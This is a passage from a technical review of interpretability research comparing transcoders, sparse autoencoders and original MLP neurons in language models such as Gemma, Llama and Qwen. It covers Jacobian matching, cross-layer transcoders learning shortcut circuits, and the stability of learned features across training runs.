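where the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all the entries are added up. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Calculating it this way would be extremely expensive for a real layer. An MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B takes in and puts out 2,560 numbers, so its Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token.

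A cheaper version multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$K\, \mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \rVert^2.$$

The constant $K$ depends on how $v$ is drawn, and it is 1 if every entry of $v$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Squaring produces terms that contain $v_j v_k$, which average to zero when $j$ and $k$ differ and equal 1 when they are the same, so only the sum of the squared differences remains. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors have three equal signs and give 12, while the other six give 4. The average is 6, which matches the sum of the squared differences. Training can use a random vector for each example, and backpropagation (the usual method for computing slopes in a network) computes the products without listing the full Jacobian.

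With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared. The features for the first three inputs remained slightly rotated, so the repair was good but incomplete.

A transcoder can also satisfy the penalty without becoming more faithful. Suppose a feature has an encoder weight of 100, a bias that keeps its activation at only 0.01, and a decoder weight of 0.01. It adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to an entry of the Jacobian, but only 0.0001 to the output. A penalty on activation size barely affects such a feature. Olah found that the tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active features, helped considerably. He also suggests penalising each active feature by the product of its encoder and decoder vector lengths. This would penalise the feature above as much as one whose encoder and decoder weights are both 1.

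Even a genuine perfect match between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the original layer may be undesirable if the layer is in superposition. Suppose the layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, the layer responds strongly to changes in one direction, but the ten neurons also make it respond weakly to changes in about nine others. Olah considers these weak responses a side effect of sharing neurons that a transcoder should not have to reproduce. Nobody has established how much mismatch would be acceptable for this reason in a real model. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a transcoder and its MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B, on a scale where 1 means the Jacobians are identical except for overall size.

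Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat its results with low confidence, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. The example still shows that a single-layer transcoder can be unfaithful, since one clear case is enough, but it is much weaker evidence that Jacobian matching would work in a language model. The Jacobian also describes only how outputs respond to small changes in inputs, so comparing Jacobians in effect tests the stand-in only on inputs very close to the recorded examples.

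### A transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers, has another way to be unfaithful. To demonstrate it, the researchers behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) set the weights of a small network by hand. The network determines whether (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) is true, where each input is +1 or −1. Its first layer has four units,

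$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1), \end{aligned}$$

and the second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The units $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The four units therefore sum to 2 when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$, and $i$ is 1 only in that case. Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, so the second layer can read the results of the first.

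The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

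A single feature can recognise a true case directly. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other 15. Four such features, one for each true case, add up to $i$. The transcoder's circuit is a lookup table of this kind, with a direct connection from the inputs to $i$, while in the network $i$ depends on the inputs only through $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

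On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), where $e$ and $g$ are both 1, intervening to set $e$ to 0 lowers $i$ to 0 in the original network but leaves it at 1 in the lookup table, where $i$ does not depend on $e$. Separate transcoders for the two layers also reconstructed everything perfectly, but they kept both steps, and their second-layer features took only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as inputs.

### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

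On a true input, the original network has three active units, two in the first layer and one in the second. One lookup feature can produce all three values and counts as only one active feature. If training limits only the number of active features, as TopK does, additional decoder vectors carry no penalty.

The tanh penalty used in Anthropic's circuit tracing penalizes a feature's decoder vectors only through their joint length. If a feature writes to 16 layers with decoder vectors of equal length, their joint length is $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times that of one vector. Sixteen separate features would incur 16 times the penalty of one. Since the penalty also levels off, a strongly active feature that writes to 16 layers may be penalized hardly more than one that writes to a single layer.

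The shortcut can be practical even for more complex computations, although doing many steps in one layer usually requires many more features. The sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active at once, and a long lookup table can have very few active entries. In the eight-input parity network from the section on decision trees, several of the seven XOR steps can be active together, but at most one of the 128 flat rules applies. The penalty would therefore tend to favour the flat list if the transcoder has room for 128 features. Size still limits the shortcut, since no real transcoder could hold a lookup table for everything a language model can read.

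The researchers think the most promising remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately and add the lengths up, so that writing to 16 layers is penalized about 16 times as much as writing to one, but they had not tested this. In the online discussion of their work, one commenter who had tried a version of it on Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were distributed over the layers.

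Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the number of decoders from more than 3,000 to about 400, so training would take less compute. But a transcoder could still skip steps within the window.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

A language model's true mechanism is unknown, so the researchers couldn't compare a transcoder with it and looked for side effects of skipping instead. If a cross-layer transcoder moves later computation into early features, it should have more active features in the early layers. They trained one on GPT-2 small with 10,000 features per layer, and the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Transcoders for individual layers, trained together on the same data, had similar numbers of active features in all layers.

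In attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B built with an existing cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the contribution to the most likely output came from features in the first two layers. With separate transcoders for each layer, all layers contributed about equally.

Both results fit the theory, but they would also fit a cross-layer transcoder that works as intended, because merging features that several layers repeat also moves activity to earlier layers. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers recommend cutting the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the later layer only adds to a feature that is already there, and break if the later layer turns the feature into something else. They ran this test on the small network but not on the language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a further preliminary sign of unfaithful cross-layer connections,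 but they also had no known mechanism to compare the connections with.

The researchers' most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with almost complete certainty. Per-layer transcoders show two groups of features behind this prediction. One promotes every form of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. In this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a little memorised information about the licence.

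The cross-layer transcoder has no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. In its graph, the features for "sell" depend mainly on first- and second-layer features that respond to particular tokens or are always active, so the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

The researchers then tested whether the present-tense features are specific to the licence. They had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Setting the features to −0.7 times their normal value changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence that Gemma could not have memorised.

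This is reasonable evidence that Gemma can use general grammar here and that the cross-layer graph omits it. But the features missed nine of the 20 lists, and suppressing features that promote the present tense should favour other forms anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced the intermediate step themselves. Olah's example gives another reason for caution with text of this kind, because copies of the licence are common online. It may have appeared many times in the transcoders' training data, and either type of transcoder could then have memorised it even if Gemma had not.

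### Whether skipped steps matter

One commenter on the work argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about a model's behaviour on new inputs, and suggested testing the small network on inputs other than +1 and −1. Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that a faithful replacement should pass such a test, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, one model could multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught at school, and both could give the correct answer on every input despite working differently.

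The lookup table made of four features illustrates both positions. It gives the same value of $i$ as the original network on all inputs between −1 and 1, including the 16 training inputs. But when $a = b$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the original network has $g = 2$ and $i = 1$, while the table gives $i = 0$. Someone who only expects inputs between −1 and 1 could use the table without getting a wrong answer.

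The table would still be wrong about what happens when someone sets $e$ to 0. An altered $e$ is a new input to the second layer, so the disagreement is largely about which changes count. The intermediate steps are not needed to predict outputs, but they matter to someone who wants to edit one, or to find out whether a model calculates an answer or looks it up.

Another commenter thought that a faithful transcoder with a single layer of features should be possible, since one layer can compute the whole function. Lange replied that it can't be faithful, because the original model takes two steps. In his view, the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to show how the original model solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

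### A language model with known features

Hand-built networks are far simpler than language models. In October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues narrowed this gap with the Sparse Transformer, the children's-story model described earlier. Only eight neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once, so the layer's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A good stand-in should recover those vectors.

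The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o mini described 100 of them from the texts that activated them most, then used the descriptions to judge whether other texts would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Small groups of neurons can also account for individual predictions. The model continues "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat", and with all but 11 neurons switched off, the probability of "eat" was 96% of its normal value. In 15 of 16 such prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach 95%, and the median was 12.

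Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer. Each had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the layer itself. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the autoencoder's was 0.038. The transcoder's decoder vectors were also closer to the true output vectors, with an average similarity 52.6% higher than the autoencoder's.

The transcoder's better result is surprising because the autoencoder had the easier task. The autoencoder receives the output it has to reconstruct, and that output has exactly the form autoencoders assume, a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list. The transcoder must also learn when each vector should appear, and Korznikov and colleagues think this added constraint is why it did better.

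The transcoder might also have benefited from having the same structure as the layer. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison with 4 and 16 active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity, using three random starts for each. The transcoder had a lower error and more similar vectors every time. With four active features, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's advantage therefore doesn't depend on an exact match in structure, although all these versions have a single layer of sparse features, like the original.

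The transcoder had low error but recovered the mechanism only partly. Its encoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.564 to the true input vectors, compared with about 0.24 expected by chance for the best match among 8,192 random directions and 1 for a perfect match. Part of the shortfall may be harmless, because features with quite different encoder vectors can have nearly identical activations on real data, as the neuron copies in *Sparse MLP Distillation* did. An ordinary MLP layer, with many neurons active at once, could be harder to recover. The comparison covers only one layer at a time, so it provides no evidence about how often cross-layer transcoders skip steps.

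## 2026: learned features compared with the original neurons

A transcoder has to be trained and does not reproduce the MLP layer's output exactly. Tests on small networks also show that it may compute that output by different steps than the layer does. The layer's own neurons already read from the residual stream and write back to it, so using them directly avoids all three problems. Researchers turned to transcoders because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons in 2025, but they only set the weaker neurons to zero and did not trace circuits through the rest. Several groups have since tested neurons more thoroughly.

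### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and computed

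$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all neurons at their averages. A circuit that does all the work scores 1. They also ran the opposite test and set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should bring the same fraction down to 0.

About 200 of the model's nearly 460,000 neurons came close to both ideals. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they treated the numbers in an MLP layer's output as neurons. Each of those numbers is a sum over all the layer's hidden neurons, and circuits built from them had to be about 100 times as large.

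The rest of the improvement came from a better estimate of each neuron's importance. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the slope of the output over several steps between two inputs. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds fixed the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the curved part of the activation function. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the slope of the output computed with those parts fixed. Many current models have gated neurons, which multiply two quantities $g$ and $u$. Using the full slope would count the whole product $gu$ once for $g$ and again for $u$, so RelP halves the slope.

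They also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the chat version of the model. This gave 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron in layer 23 was usually enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

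This is good evidence that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour, but weaker evidence that people can interpret such circuits, since the final account left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the grouping step with a language model that sorts units by their descriptions. In graphs of transcoder features, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 capital-city questions. The method can also sort neurons, but its labels were too coarse for arithmetic.

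### Neurons on a benchmark for features

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) measured how interpretable individual neurons are using SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for sparse autoencoders. In one test, a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, transcoder features scored 0.790, autoencoder features 0.782 and the layer's own neurons 0.710. The neurons' score rose to 0.772 when the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons on each token.

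However, the neurons of a network with random weights scored 0.679, so the test has little room to separate good units from bad ones. In another test, which checks whether a few units can identify a concept such as sentiment, the random network (0.798) scored higher than the ten-neuron version (0.768). The similar scores are therefore only modest evidence that neurons and learned features are equally good.

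One of the researchers also judged 50 random units of each type without knowing which type each was. They found a clear pattern in 27 transcoder features, 18 thresholded neurons, 15 autoencoder features and 14 ordinary neurons. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features that responded to surface patterns, such as a particular word. Eleven of its features responded to a broader concept, compared with eight or nine for each of the other types.

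Ye and colleagues then compared the output vectors of the 16,384 transcoder features with those of the layer's 9,216 neurons. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, and 66% were below 0.3 with every neuron. This comparison can't show whether the transcoder separated concepts that the neurons mix or learned features that the layer doesn't use.

### Splitting a gated neuron by sign

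Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this overlap in much more detail. They began by defining what a gated neuron responds to. Such a neuron has two weight vectors and computes

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \sigma(g)\,u,$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. A strong activation is therefore roughly the product

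$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\big].$$

The activation is large and positive when the input points along the sum of the two weight vectors, and large and negative when it points along their difference. For example, $g = 3$ and $u = 3$ give an activation of about 9, while $g = 3$ and $u = -3$ give about −9. The neuron multiplies its output vector by the activation, so the two cases push the residual stream in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski count them as two separate units, each with one input direction and one output vector, so a layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 units instead of 10,240. On each token they keep the strongest few dozen units and set the others to zero.

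This makes the layer look like a narrow transcoder, so its units can be compared with learned features. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with a neuron's input direction and its decoder vector passes the same threshold with that neuron's output vector. Such a match is very unlikely to be chance, because in 2,560 dimensions a random direction typically has a similarity below 0.1 even with the closest of 20,480 others. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a distinct cluster, though the threshold that best separates them varies.

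Neuron features match their neurons in activations as well as in weights. For the median feature, if we pick one token on which the feature is active and one on which it isn't, the matching neuron is more active on the first about 98% of the time. But the features are more selective. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they were active about a third as often as their neurons.

The definition would miss copies like those in *Sparse MLP Distillation*, because their encoder vectors differed too much from the originals'.

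### How much of a transcoder consists of neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the definition to 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the later half of each model, neuron features made up 14% to 59% of all active features, and in seven of the 13 transcoders they made up more than half. They were a much smaller share of the features each transcoder contains, from 3.6% to 31%, because they are active far more often than other features. This helps explain why Ye and colleagues found so few matches when they counted each feature once.

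Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38%. In the first third of the layers, they made up no more than a third of the nodes, and that share usually fell when the graph kept only its most influential nodes. Neurons in early layers may have more mixed meanings, which would make training less likely to produce copies of them.

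### Training again from another random start

If a feature reflects something in the original layer, a second training run should produce it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features appeared in both runs.

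Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder similarities to some feature in the other run were both above 0.7.

| Features in the transcoder | Shared between runs | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
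| 1,048,576 | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features reappeared. For the other features, the rate was about 9% in the smallest transcoder, 3% in the middle one and 1% in the largest. Making the transcoder 32 times as wide raised the number of shared features only from 9,800 to 22,000, which is close to the layer's 20,480 units.

These transcoders use TopK, and JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. One with 262,144 features had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 shared ones, so at least 54,000 features reappeared without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these. The claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer is therefore too broad, especially since most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU.

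Comparing trained features with their random starting weights shows the same difference. In the TopK transcoder, features that don't match a neuron kept a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting direction, while features that do match one had turned almost completely away from theirs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features of both types had moved far from their starting directions.

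A feature that fails to reappear in another training run isn't necessarily arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But the unstable features from different runs lay in much the same lower-dimensional subspace. Different runs may yield different descriptions of that subspace, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. These autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, so it remains open whether the unstable features of transcoders behave the same way.

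### Which features match the layer's response

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared Jacobians, which are tables of how a layer's outputs respond to small input changes. Each active transcoder feature adds one term to the transcoder's Jacobian, so they could calculate the Jacobian for any subset of features. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the layer's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, with a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. In late layers, an equal number of the layer's own neurons matched it at least as well as the full transcoder did.

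The low score for the other features suggests that they help to reproduce the layer's output without reproducing how the layer responds to its input. Some of the mismatch may come from the side effects of superposition that Olah thinks a transcoder should not have to copy, in which case a feature could have a low score and still be right. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this first-order match and did not compare how the layer and the transcoder respond when someone switches a feature off.

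### What each does better

Thresholded neurons with a trained linear correction reconstruct a layer's output less accurately than transcoders but preserve the model's predictions better. The correction multiplies the layer's thresholded output by a matrix, which in effect gives every neuron a new output vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained this matrix partly to reduce the KL divergence from the original model and gave the transcoders no such correction, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the extra training. Without the correction, the neurons did worse than the transcoders on both measures.

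The researchers used 113 classification tasks, on topics such as sentiment, toxicity and programming languages, to see which concepts the units represent. In all eight models, the single best neuron for each task did at least as well on average as the single best transcoder feature.

Word pairs gave the opposite result. For each of 1,500 pairs such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit that best distinguished the pair from either word alone, then looked at the text that activated it most. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the pair for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and none of the chosen neurons. Eight neurons together could still detect most pairs very reliably, so the layer contains the information, but no single neuron responds specifically to the pair. The transcoder result also depends on the training method. For Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% with one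 method and 2.6% with ordinary TopK training.

How clear a neuron looks depends on which activations people examine. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit a further text belonged to. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the texts came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably less accurate for neurons when they came from the whole range. A description based on a neuron's strongest examples can therefore be accurate for those examples but wrong for weaker activations.

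In attribution graphs, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token, but TopK transcoders did not. A graph that included every neuron would have a perfect score but be far too large to read. The score reflects how little a graph relies on error terms, so transcoders can score higher even where neurons preserve the predictions better.

Researchers can still use graphs of neurons to find useful units. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and repeatedly rejected its answers until it expressed frustration. They selected 41 neurons related to apology or distress from a neuron graph, then reversed and quadrupled the neurons' output vectors. The share of conversations with a high frustration rating fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

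### Addition in Llama

Arithmetic is a case where researchers had already identified the important neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. These neurons fall into groups that track the sum with different periods. For example, a signal with period 2 distinguishes even sums from odd ones, and a signal with period 10 depends only on the sum's last digit.

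Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of the three transcoders they tried, a published one with 131,072 features had the most, 87. Of these, 63 had decoder vectors closely aligned with one of the 28 neurons and activated similarly to that neuron across pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. The other 24 were less similar to any neuron, and only ten were active on addition problems.

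Removing the contributions of all 87 features cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, while zeroing the 28 neurons cut it to 23.6%. The transcoder had therefore captured most of a mechanism that was already visible in the neurons.

The main text attributes the fall to 30.6% to neuron features, but the appendix shows that removing just the 63 closely aligned features lowered accuracy only to 75.2%. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. Removing those 24 alone had no noticeable effect, but removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 percentage points. The 24 features evidently carry part of the signal, but the model needs them only when the other 63 are removed.

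### The word "red"

In another case, the transcoder did clarify what the neurons were doing. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined layer 22. Three of the neurons active on that word have mixed meanings. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

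One of their own TopK transcoders had two features whose strongest activations were all on "red" and that did not count as neuron features. The decoder vector of one was approximately

$$0.68\,d_{\text{red/transparent}} + 0.38\,d_{\text{colours}} + 0.15\,d_{\text{rid/rig}} + 0.09\,d_{\text{R}},$$

where each $d$ is the output vector of a neuron, named after what activates it. This sum had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the feature, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The feature seems to combine a neuron that is active on "red" with one for colours, which excludes "transparent".

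This is how a transcoder is supposed to resolve superposition, but the evidence is preliminary. It comes from one prompt. The graph from a Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer contained only neuron features, and one of them still mixed "red" with "transparent". Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure whether the original model uses such combined features.

### Models with many experts

The 13 transcoders are all for dense base models, in which every neuron in a layer runs on every token. Most of the strongest open models use a mixture of experts, which divides a layer into many small networks and runs only a few of them on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran only preliminary tests on mixture-of-experts models. Their main results also concern single-layer transcoders, and they checked only two small examples of cross-layer transcoders.

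A mixture-of-experts layer has far more neurons, which reduces the transcoder's advantage in width. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has room for about two features per neuron, one for each sign. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such a transcoder, only about a quarter of the neurons had a matching feature. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another mixture-of-experts model, 20.1% of the neurons chosen for word pairs were most active on a text containing the pair, compared with none in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that transcoders have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which in practice would rule out transcoders for most mixture-of-experts models.
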